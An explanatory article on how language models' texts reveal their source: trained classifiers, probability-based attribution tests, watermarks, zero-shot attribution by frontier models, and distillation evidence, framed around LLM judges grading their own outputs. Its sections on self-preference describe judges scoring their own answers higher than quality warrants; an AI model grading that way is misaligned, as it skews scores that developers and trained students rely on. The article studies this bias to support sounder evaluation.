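# Language models recognizing their own outputs and identifying which model wrote a text

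## Graders, students and the source of an answer

Texts from language models carry traces of the model that wrote them. Trained software can often use those traces to identify the model, and some language models can, to a degree, tell their own text from text by others. Both abilities matter for evaluation because language models now do much of the grading of language models' answers, and the answers a model grades may include its own.

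Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same thousand questions. The developers of a new system prompt A to score all two thousand answers from 1 to 10. They then delete the column that records which model wrote each answer and train another model, the student, to predict the score from the question and answer alone.

Suppose that A, as grader, gives its own answers half a point more than equally good answers from B. A student that never receives the models' names may still learn to score A's text half a point higher, because it still sees the answers word for word.

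The *source* of an answer is the model or person that wrote it. A *source label* is explicit information about the source placed next to the text, such as a model name or the words "your own answer". The *grader* is the model or person that scores the answer. In *blind grading*, the grader gets the unchanged text without a source label. A *source preference* is any systematic effect of the source on the grade when quality is equal. When a grader rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, this is usually called *self-preference*. The developers hid the names from the student, but it is not yet clear whether they also hid them from A, so A may not have graded blind.

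Real pipelines look much like this. To build UltraFeedback, a preference dataset for training, researchers collected outputs from a diverse set of language models and had GPT-4 rank them.

### What a language model computes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each possible next *token*, a word or a piece of one). In their example the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives .44 to "all", .33 to "the", .15 to "your" and .08 to "that". To write, the model draws a word according to these probabilities, appends it and computes a new distribution. After "all" it gives .77 to "the", .17 to "your", .04 to "our" and .02 to "of". Three quantities follow from these numbers, here with natural logarithms:

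- The *log-probability* of a text is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. For "all the" it is ln .44 + ln .77, or about −1.08.
- *Perplexity* converts that sum into a figure per token, so that long and short texts become comparable: $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$. For "all the" it is about 1.7, and for the less expected "all our" about 7.5.
- *Entropy*, $-\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w)$, measures how spread out the prediction is before the next word arrives. It is about 1.21 after "thanks for" and falls to about 0.71 after "all".

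A text's perplexity depends on the model used to compute it. A text has high *familiarity* for a judge when it has low perplexity under that judge. A's answers tend to be familiar to A because A mostly drew words to which it gave high probability, but B, or a person with a plain style, can write text that is just as predictable under A. Comparing A's perplexity with B's on the same answer takes more care, because perplexity also depends on how each model splits text into tokens.

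A model's probabilities come from its weights, the numbers that developers adjust in pretraining until the model predicts enormous amounts of text well. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the weights further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the grader in the running case is still A and makes the same predictions as A. The student's weights do change during fine-tuning, partly in response to the grader's scores.

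### Judges and the order of the answers

A language model that evaluates answers is called a *judge*. It can score one answer at a time or choose the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of each method. The number of possible pairs grows quadratically with the number of models, while single scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. In their tests, GPT-4 as judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

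Pairwise choice is also subject to *position bias*, a tendency to favor the answer in a certain position. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of very similar answers by calling GPT-3.5 twice on each question, then showed every pair to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75% of cases. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose from 24% to 56%, so part of the apparent position bias was a bias toward the name "Assistant A".

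Newer judges still show position bias, but its size and direction vary, so a constant taken from one judge can't correct for the bias of another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts after a swap for 76% of pairs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44% with Qwen-3-4B and 25% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran a swap test on summaries and found 908 order-dependent verdicts for Claude-Haiku-4.5 and 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second summary in both orders in 87% of its 908 cases and the first in both orders once. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites a benchmark on which eight of nine judges favored the first option, "A".

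The common remedy for position bias is to run the comparison in both orders. Write the judge's margin in favor of A's answer as $q + s + b$ when that answer comes first and $q + s - b$ when it comes second, where $q$ is the difference in quality, $s$ the source preference and $b$ the position bias. Averaging the two cancels the position bias and leaves $q + s$. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, average the judge's confidence over both orders, after finding that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reversed their choice in 25%, 58% and 89% of cases when the answers were swapped. Zheng and colleagues instead count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise record a tie.

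The choice between these rules affects a student's training data. If the two answers are equally good, the source preference is 0.5 and the position bias is 1, the margins are +1.5 and −0.5. Averaging them gives +0.5 for A, so the source preference stays in the training data. The stricter rule gives a tie, which removes the preference on this pair.

Neither rule separates $q$ from $s$. A's half-point lead could come from favoritism or from better answers, and collecting more verdicts from the same judge will not settle which. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) similarly argues that comparison data alone perfectly confounds quality with a judge's taste in presentation, such as a preference for more elaborate answers, and that separating them requires a further assumption. Some outside measure of quality is needed. Even with human votes for comparison, Zheng and colleagues could not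 determine whether their judges favored themselves.

### Reward models

A *reward model* is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to output a single number for an answer instead of a next word. The training data consist of pairs in which a human or another language model has chosen one answer over the other. The standard model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer $o$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,o)$ and sets

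$$P(o_1 \text{ beats } o_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,o_1)-r(x,o_2))}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen, and a score 0.5 higher raises that to about 62%. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A as grader picks its own answer in 62% of equally good pairs, a reward model can fit those choices well only by scoring A's text about 0.5 higher, so it has to distinguish A's answers from the others by their text.

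Reward models are therefore students in the sense of the running case. What they learn can also pass to an assistant, since developers train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Learning from an imperfect supervisor

A student that trains on a grader's scores can end up in two different places. It may learn what the scores were meant to measure, the quality of the answers, or it may learn to predict the grader, half point included. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this choice for strong students with weak supervisors. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label fresh examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those imperfect labels. A second copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels, served as the ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

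$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If a supervisor has 60% accuracy, its student has 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. When a student beats its supervisor, the result is called *weak-to-strong generalization*.

This is odd, because the training objective rewards agreement with the supervisor, even on its mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. They hoped that the strong model would already represent the task well from pretraining, so that imperfect labels would only need to bring out what it had learned. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups other explanations by whether they assume that the student has greater capacity than the teacher, has different regularization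 (restraints on how closely it fits its training data), or stops training before it absorbs the teacher's errors. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that weak supervision typically recovers only part of the gap and that naive fine-tuning can overfit the weak labels' errors.

The kind of error matters more here than the amount. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) treats the student as a filter that transmits some of a supervisor's errors and removes others, so the more accurate of two supervisors need not be the better teacher. If A sometimes gives a 6 at random to an answer that deserves a 7, such errors tend to cancel out over two thousand answers. But the extra half point A gives its own text recurs on a thousand of them, always in the same direction. Burns and colleagues identify systematic errors that are easy to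 learn as the ones a student might imitate. A source preference is systematic by definition, and how easy it is to learn depends on how clearly the text reveals its source. This concern applies whether or not the student is stronger than its grader.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Talk of a model "recognizing" or "favoring" its own work can run together several claims that need different evidence. For A, B, the grader and the student they are:

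1. A's answers carry a *signature*, regularities that distinguish them from B's.
2. A classifier can read the signature and name the source from the text alone, which is *attribution*.
3. A can tell its own answers from B's, which is *self-recognition*.
4. The grader's scores depend on the source.
5. The student learns that dependence.

Each can be true while the next is false.

Two models can have consistently different styles and still be hard to tell apart from a single answer. If the only difference is that model A writes "moreover" three times per thousand words and model B twice, scattered at random, the difference is unmistakable over a million words. But a hundred-word answer from either model will usually contain no "moreover". Given equal numbers of such answers from each model, the best possible classifier would identify the right source about 54% of the time.

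Suppose the signature is stronger, so that a classifier trained on a few thousand labeled answers from A and B nearly always identifies the source. A has had no such training, and may do no better than chance when asked whether it wrote a given answer. Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 could not tell its own news summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, it recognized its own summaries with over 90% accuracy, so the text must already have contained the information needed to distinguish them. They use "self-recognition" to mean only this ability to distinguish, and don't claim that the model has any notion of itself.

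A might also pick out its own answers every time someone asks, yet grade them without favor. If the questions are sums and the grading prompt demands a 10 for the right number and a 1 for any other, the source can't affect the score from a grader that follows the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues stress that a model can also prefer text it generated without recognizing it as its own. A grader that prefers numbered lists will favor A if A writes more of them than B does, but it would favor a list from B just as much. Scores can depend on the source even when the text has no signature, if the grader sees a source label.

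Such labels also give the simplest case of a dependence that no student can learn. Suppose the questions are multiple choice, so that each answer is a single letter, and A sees the names when it grades. It gives the correct answer, C, a 7.5 under its own name and a 7.0 under B's. The student doesn't see the names, so it gets the same question and letter with two different scores. If both scores are equally common, its best prediction is 7.25, whoever wrote the C. If the answers are essays, A's text and B's text differ, and the student could learn the half-point difference from the writing. It may still fail to, since in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

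## What in a text gives away the model that wrote it

For a question $x$, a language model gives every possible answer $y$ a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Call it $P_A(y\mid x)$ for model A and $P_B(y\mid x)$ for model B. The *total variation distance* between the two models on that question is

$$d(x)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|P_A(y\mid x)-P_B(y\mid x)\right|.$$

The total variation distance $d$ between two models' answers is 0 when both models give each answer with the same probability and 1 when no answer can come from both. If a coin toss decides which model answers, the best possible guess at the source is right with probability $(1+d)/2$. In the earlier example of "moreover", $d$ is about 0.08, so the best guess is right about 54% of the time.

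A signature is the part of the difference between models that recurs across questions. The distance between two models can be large on single questions even if they have no signature. Suppose each model always writes its most probable answer, and when a user asks for the name of a fruit, A writes "apple" and B writes "pear". The distance on that question is 1, but knowing this doesn't help anyone guess which model wrote an answer about rivers. A test for a signature therefore needs questions that the classifier has not seen.

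Attribution starts from a text that already exists. Identifying the model behind a chat service is easier, because one can repeatedly send it questions that the candidate models are known to answer differently. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attribution from such probing, and also from methods that plant a secret response to a trigger in a model so that its owner can later prove ownership.

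A *watermark* is a signal that the provider adds on purpose. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) describes a scheme in which the provider divides the vocabulary into a green and a red list and makes green tokens slightly more likely. Anyone who knows the lists can check a text for an excess of green tokens. Text without a watermark can still have a signature.

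### Why models with similar training still differ

Most language models share an architecture, a training objective and much of their pretraining data. They differ in the rest of the data and in *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how well a classifier could tell four models apart before and after post-training. Its accuracy was 87.3% on the base models, which had only been pretrained, and 96.3% on the finished assistants. Guessing would give 25%. The two results are not fully comparable, because the base models continued web text while the assistants answered instructions.

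Two further experiments in the same paper isolate the effect of fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama3.1-8b and Gemma2-9b, which come from different companies, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. The classifier's accuracy on this pair fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, with chance at 50%. They then fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. In these cases the signature came mostly from the fine-tuning data and only slightly from the base model. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) similarly finds that models acquire their distinct conventions during supervised fine-tuning, and that later preference training reshapes some of them.

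Modarres and colleagues cite work in which models could be told apart even though they differed only in training details, such as their random starting weights or the order of their data. Sampling settings contribute little. Sun and colleagues generated answers from one Llama model with four sampling methods, and their classifiers told pairs of methods apart with only 50% to 59.6% accuracy. When distinguishing among five temperatures, which control how often a model picks less likely tokens, the classifiers were 37.9% accurate, with chance at 20%.

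### Training a classifier to name the source

For their main experiment, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues and instructions. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They built their classifier from a *text-embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. They added a final layer with one output for each candidate model, then fine-tuned the whole classifier to predict which model wrote an answer from its first 512 tokens.

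The classifier identified which of five models wrote an answer with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. For pairs of models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% (GPT-4o and DeepSeek) to 99.9% (Gemini and DeepSeek). The 99.3% accuracy for GPT-4o and Claude implies a total variation distance of roughly 0.99 or more between their answers to these prompts, so almost no answer is equally likely to come from either model.

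The result holds across different sets of prompts and doesn't require an advanced classifier. With the four smaller assistants (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), classifiers trained on answers to one prompt collection scored between 88.3% and 99.1% on answers to three others. ELMo and BERT, two embedding models from 2018, reached about 91% on the five large models. Accuracy on the smaller assistants was already 40.3% with 10 training samples and leveled off at about 10,000 samples.

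The student in the running example is also a fine-tuned language model, so it starts with much the same ability to detect the signature, but it trains on scores rather than on which model wrote each text.

### Word choice, markup and content

To find which features of a text identify the model that wrote it, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in several ways, then trained and tested classifiers on the altered text. The results therefore measure how much information about the source survives each change, not how well a classifier trained on the original answers would perform on the altered ones.

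| What the classifier saw | Five large models (%) | Four smaller assistants (%) | Four base models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Words only, no punctuation or markup | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Markup only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrase | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
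| Chinese translation | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Chance | 20 | 25 | 25 |

When the words of each text were shuffled, leaving only which words occur and how often, a classifier still identified the model with 88.9% accuracy. A much simpler classifier, which weighs the frequencies of single words and word pairs, reached 85.5% on the five large models. The phrases it found most distinctive were often transitions, with "such as", "certainly" and "overall" pointing to GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" to Claude. Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the others. Openings are especially revealing, since the first token alone gave about 50% accuracy. The shuffling test cannot fully separate style from content, because a shuffled answer keeps its topic words. If one model always adds a paragraph about costs, the word "cost"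 identifies it even if its style is neutral.

To test markup alone, the researchers replaced all ordinary text with "xxx" and kept the bold type, italics, headers, lists and code blocks. A classifier could still identify which of the five large models wrote a text 73.1% of the time. Markup is therefore informative, but a classifier doesn't need it. For the smaller assistants, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when they were told to write plain text, and to 93.0% when they were told to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words.

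GPT-4o mini produced the paraphrases, translations and summaries. Translation into Chinese replaces nearly every English word, so the classifier's 91.8% accuracy on the translated texts can't come from how often a model uses English words such as "certainly". Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact wording for identifying the model.

This conclusion may be too strong, because a translation also keeps the length of an answer, the order of its points and probably its lists and headings. A one-paragraph summary removes most of these, so the 58.1% result for summaries better indicates how much content alone contributes.

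Modarres and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could identify the model behind a text after paraphrasing and the removal of surface cues. They collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts from eight models, each from a different family, so chance accuracy was 12.5%. The classifier reached 81.4% on the original answers and 71.9% on full paraphrases. Accuracy fell to 55.9% when the researchers also cut the opening and closing words and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. With all these changes, accuracy based on layout and punctuation fell from 52.4% to 23.1%, while accuracy based on word and character frequencies fell from 80.1% to 53.9%. When the classifier had only fifty words of the fully altered text, its accuracy was 22% to 27%.

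How easily models can be told apart depends as much on the task as on how the text was altered. In a test on prompts from a new collection, the same eight models were easy to tell apart when they gave advice (95.3% accuracy), wrote creatively (87.8%) or explained something (84.7%). Accuracy dropped to 35.9% when they rewrote a given text and 39.4% when they combined given sources, because such prompts determine most of the content and structure. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports a similar limit for scientific abstracts that different models had polished, with accuracy of 80% to 90% for pairs of models and about 60% for four classes. A grader that scores edits or summaries therefore has less of a signature to react to than one that scores essays. Two models can also be told apart without any wording if they tend to choose different options on the same multiple-choice questions.

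### Testing a text's probability under a candidate

Anyone who can see the candidates' token probabilities can attribute a text without training a classifier. In the simplest version, which Radvand and colleagues analyze, one computes the average negative log-probability per token (the logarithm of perplexity) under each candidate and names the candidate with the lowest value. If B wrote the text, A's value exceeds B's by an amount that approaches the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

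$$D(p_B\,\|\,p_A)=\sum_w p_B(w)\ln\frac{p_B(w)}{p_A(w)},$$

where $w$ runs over the possible next tokens. A divergence of 0.05 per token looks negligible. Over 300 tokens it adds up to 15, and a text with that margin is about three million times as probable under B as under A.

Often only one candidate is available, and the question is whether A wrote the text or something else did. The test then compares how surprising the text was to A with how surprising A expected it to be. It attributes the text to A if

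$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_A(w_n\mid w_{<n})-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H_n\right|\le t,$$

where $H_n$ is A's entropy just before token $n$ and $t$ is a tolerance. In the example of "So long and thanks for", the entropies before the two next words were 1.21 and 0.71, with an average of 0.96. The continuation "all the" has an average surprise of 0.54, which is 0.42 too low, and "all our" has 2.02, which is 1.06 too high. Two words settle nothing, but in a long text by A such deviations cancel and the difference approaches zero.

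The test fails for some sources. If A gives two words a probability of 50% each at every step, every sequence of those words has exactly the expected surprise, so the test would attribute to A even a text that only repeats the first word. Radvand and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a minimum gap between the surprise of other sources' text and A's entropy. Under their assumptions, they prove that the rates of false attributions and misses both shrink exponentially with the length of the text.

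These guarantees are loose for texts of ordinary length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a generous tolerance of $t=1$, the formula guarantees a miss rate below 5% only for texts longer than about 33,000 tokens. In experiments, the test did better than the formula guarantees. The researchers gave four open models the first 30 tokens of news articles and Wikipedia passages, had them write 300-token texts, and compared probabilities among the four candidates. False attributions never exceeded 2%. Misses were at most 4%, except for Llama 3, where the test missed 14% of the news texts and 10% of the Wikipedia texts. The researchers tried the single-candidate test only on distinguishing models from human writers, so its error rate against other models is unknown.

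The main practical obstacle is access to token probabilities, which some providers return but Anthropic's interface to Claude does not. One can estimate them by sampling the model repeatedly at each position. In most of Radvand and colleagues' settings, about 1,000 samples per position gave estimates close to the exact probabilities. Another option is to build a stand-in for each closed model from a collection of its texts. With this method, *kNNProxy* (2026) attributed texts among four older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude-Instant, with an average accuracy of 84%.

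### Comparing many samples at once

When many answers come from the same unknown source, one can ask whether the whole collection has the same distribution as a candidate's answers. Sun and colleagues mention work by Gao, Liang and Guestrin that runs such tests on sets of outputs to check whether the underlying models are identical. A standard statistic for this purpose is the *maximum mean discrepancy*. Given a measure $k$ of the similarity of two texts, its square is

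$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)],$$

where $a,a'$ are answers from one source and $b,b'$ from the other. It is zero if the distributions are the same. For a rough idea of its size, Sun and colleagues' figures for word overlap will do: 0.660 on average for two answers by one model to the same prompt, and 0.499 for answers by different models. That gives $0.660+0.660-2(0.499)\approx 0.32$. To find out whether chance could produce such a value, one shuffles the answers between the two collections many times and recomputes it. Declaring a difference only when the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%.

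The miss rate depends on the number of samples. In the "moreover" example, counting the word gives the right source about 84% of the time with a hundred answers from the same model, and about 99% with five hundred. Radvand and colleagues show that for any test on $n$ independent draws, the two error rates add up to at least $\frac{1}{2}e^{-nD}$, where $D$ is the divergence per draw. For the counts of "moreover", $D$ is about 0.019, so a test needs at least 200 answers to bring the sum below 1%.

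Pooling texts can also reveal how models are related. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six models fine-tuned by their makers on outputs from GPT, Claude or Gemini. A method trained to separate those three families assigned most of each model's texts (63.3% to 93.6%) to the right teacher. It also assigned 85.2% of texts from Kimi-K2.6 to Claude. Because the method had only three families to choose from, this result is evidence that Kimi's texts resemble Claude's but does not establish that Kimi trained on Claude's outputs.

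A student that learns from scores cannot pool answers in this way, because it receives them one at a time with their sources mixed. It therefore depends on how much a single answer reveals about its source.

### Why models of one family are hardest to separate

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart text from four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Its accuracy was 59.8%, where chance is 25%. For pairs of sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%. Modarres and colleagues obtained 61.4% to 72.1% for pairs of Llama models, and the lowest figure was for two sizes of the same release.

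Models of one family usually share pretraining data and training procedures, so the divergence between their next-token probabilities is small. This makes them harder to tell apart. In Radvand and colleagues' bound for known candidates, halving the divergence quadruples the length of text needed for the same guarantee. A grader that relies only on the text would also have trouble favoring one model in such a family without favoring the others.

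Models with shared ancestry can still be easy to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5-7b from its post-trained version with 96.8% accuracy. Modarres and colleagues reached 99.6% accuracy in distinguishing Mistral-NeMo 12B from a smaller model distilled from it. Llama and Gemma, which have no common ancestor, became hard to tell apart after training on the same dialogues. Similar training in the last stages seems to make models harder to distinguish than shared ancestry does.

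Llama 3's misses in the probability test only partly fit this pattern. Radvand and colleagues attribute them to Llama 2 being among the candidates. But on the news texts, Llama 3 was the only model with misses, so it must have written all the texts that the test credited to the wrong model. The test credited them to Llama 2 and to the unrelated Falcon at the same rate, 2% after rounding.

### Newer models and converging styles

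Classifiers can still be trained to identify which recent model wrote a text. Ko and colleagues applied Sun and colleagues' method to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and one model each from Mistral and Llama. The texts were prose of roughly 90 to 220 words, without headings, lists or opening remarks, and the classifier was trained on about 30,000 examples from each model. Its accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 20% for chance. On patent abstracts and forum questions, neither of which it had seen in training, its accuracy was 95.0%.

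Accuracy in naming the family fell further, to 72.0%, when later versions replaced the models from training, such as Opus 5 for Opus 4.6, and to 65.3% when the kind of text changed as well. Ko and colleagues' own method scored 84.3% and 74.3% in the same two conditions. It adapts an open model separately to each family's text, computes the probability of every token under each adaptation, and limits how much any one token can count. A family's signature therefore persists only partly from one release to the next.

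Models' styles seem to be converging by some measures and diverging by others. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared embeddings of creative answers from different providers' models over three years. On a task asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* also finds that overall embedding similarity rose between 2024 and 2026, but that differences in wording, detailed content and conversational conventions widened over the same period, and each model's own answers became more alike.

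Attribution can remain accurate under both trends. Two models can make increasingly similar points while keeping different habits of phrasing, and if each model's answers vary less, a smaller difference between the models is enough to tell them apart. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) argues that convergence makes attribution much harder, but in its tests language models had to name the source without training or a list of candidates, a far more open task than choosing among five.

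## Language models naming the source of a text without training

Researchers can show an ordinary language model a text and ask which model wrote it. They call this *zero-shot* attribution because the prompt contains instructions but no examples. A trained classifier learns to pick from a short list of sources by seeing thousands of labeled examples, while an ordinary model relies on what it happened to learn about other models' writing during its own training.

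*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested how well language models can name the source of a text without training. It used texts that 34 models from 11 labs wrote from the same 75 prompts: 25 for short stories, 25 based on news articles from October 2026, and 25 for op-eds. A few refusals left 2,542 texts. The median length was about 2,000 words for stories, 874 for news articles and 1,008 for op-eds.

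Five models were the detectors: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 4 Argon from Google, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each detector received one text at a time and had to name the developer, the model family and the exact version. It had no web access, tools, writing samples or list of candidates. Each detector also had to list its observations, with quotations from the text, and state which factor decided its answer. In separate tasks, the strongest models matched commercial detectors at telling AI prose from human prose, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews.

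### Labs, families and exact models

The table gives the percentage of texts whose source each detector named correctly. A family is a product line such as Claude Opus, and an exact model is a release such as Claude Opus 5.5.

| Detector | Exact model | Family | Lab, all texts | Lab, for texts from the eight smaller labs | Lab, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
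| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.7 | 41.0 | 59.9 | 35.1 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 49.7 | 19.8 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.1 | 27.9 | 44.8 | 12.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.1 | 7.9 | 22.6 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0 | 3.1 | 11.1 | 0.1 | 28.7 |

Without a candidate list there is no fixed chance level, but always giving the same answer provides a rough baseline. A detector that always answered "Anthropic" would be right about 12% of the time, because Claude models wrote 299 of the texts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored slightly lower. A detector that recognized every text from the three largest labs and none from the others would score 38%.

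Fable 5.2's 99.8% means that it misses almost no text from the three largest labs. But when it names Anthropic it is right only 51% of the time, and when it names OpenAI, only 39%. It credits these two labs with most texts from xAI and MiniMax, about half of those from Zhipu and over a third of those from Moonshot. These figures imply that it named Anthropic or OpenAI for roughly 1,350 texts, although their models wrote only 599. When it names one of the eight smaller labs, it is right 79% of the time. How often each answer is right depends on the mix of writers, and the percentages for Anthropic and OpenAI would be higher in a collection with fewer texts from the smaller labs.

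Detectors name the exact model more often when that model has been public for longer. Fable 5.2 correctly named the model for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts from the 24 models released in 2026. Its overall score implies that it was right for about a quarter of texts from the seven models released in between. Opus 5.5 was right for about half of the texts from the three oldest models and none from the 2026 models. When wrong, both detectors usually named an older model from the same lab.

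Trained classifiers distinguish recent models almost perfectly, so these failures don't show that recent releases write alike. A detector can answer "GPT-6.1 Sol" only if it has learned that name and linked it to a style, and little or no text about a new model exists when its contemporaries are in training. Identifying the lab is easier because writing habits carry over from one of its releases to the next. Opus 5.5 usually named the right lab even for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which both came out after it.

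Desai and colleagues suggest that exposure to each lab's text explains much of the difference between labs. Detectors recognize the labs whose text they have probably seen most, and language models write a growing part of the web. But exposure alone does not explain why detectors attribute so many texts from smaller labs to Anthropic and OpenAI in particular.

### Distillation or a familiar default

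*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a cheap way for a company to acquire a competitor's capabilities. The distilled model may pick up the teacher's style along with its skills, as Llama and Gemma did after being trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues.

A watermark makes this transfer easy to measure. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a watermarked model continued 40,000 short web passages and researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the results. The watermark test flagged about 80% of the fine-tuned model's texts, compared with about 1% of texts from a control model whose teacher had no watermark. A model's natural style is less regular than a watermark's planted preference for certain tokens, but it would pass to the distilled model in the same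 way, through the teacher's choice of words.

In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the three best detectors (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon) attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba of distilling Claude. Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and US agencies say that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5.

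The misattributions are consistent with these reports, but that is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Alibaba and MiniMax have also been accused of distilling both Claude and GPT-5, so the reports would have been consistent with a misattribution to either model.

A detector may instead name a well-known lab because it does not recognize the writer. Release dates make this a serious possibility for Fable 5.2, whose training data end in June 2026. It named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) and 77% by Kimi K2.6 (April), but for none by Kimi K3 (July). It named Alibaba for 89% of texts by Qwen3.6 27B (April), but for only 1% by Qwen3.8 27B (August). For both labs, accuracy fell sharply between the last release before the cutoff and the first one after it, as one would expect if Fable 5.2 were guessing about models it had never encountered.

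The cutoff can't fully explain this, though, because Fable 5.2 still recognized almost every text from later models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If Kimi K3 wrote just like Kimi K2.6, Fable 5.2 should have named Moonshot as the source of K3's texts too. Either Moonshot's style changed, or Fable 5.2 hadn't learned it well enough to recognize it in a new model.

To separate the explanations, Desai and colleagues checked which features the detectors cited. When the detectors attributed texts by open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) to Claude, they usually cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests that Claude was a default answer. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors noted the same dry wit in these models' texts as in Claude's, and they found Claude's traits far less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models.

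Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude, and Argon attributed 93%. Both also attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude, but they cited far more of Claude's traits for K3. They therefore seem to have answered "Claude" largely by default for K2 and because of actual resemblance for K3.

The researchers also ran a stylometric analysis, which measures features of style in the texts directly, without relying on the detectors' judgment. They found the same shifts toward Claude and GPT, even after removing the information-dense style that recent models share, so the resemblance is unlikely to be only an artifact of the detectors' guessing.

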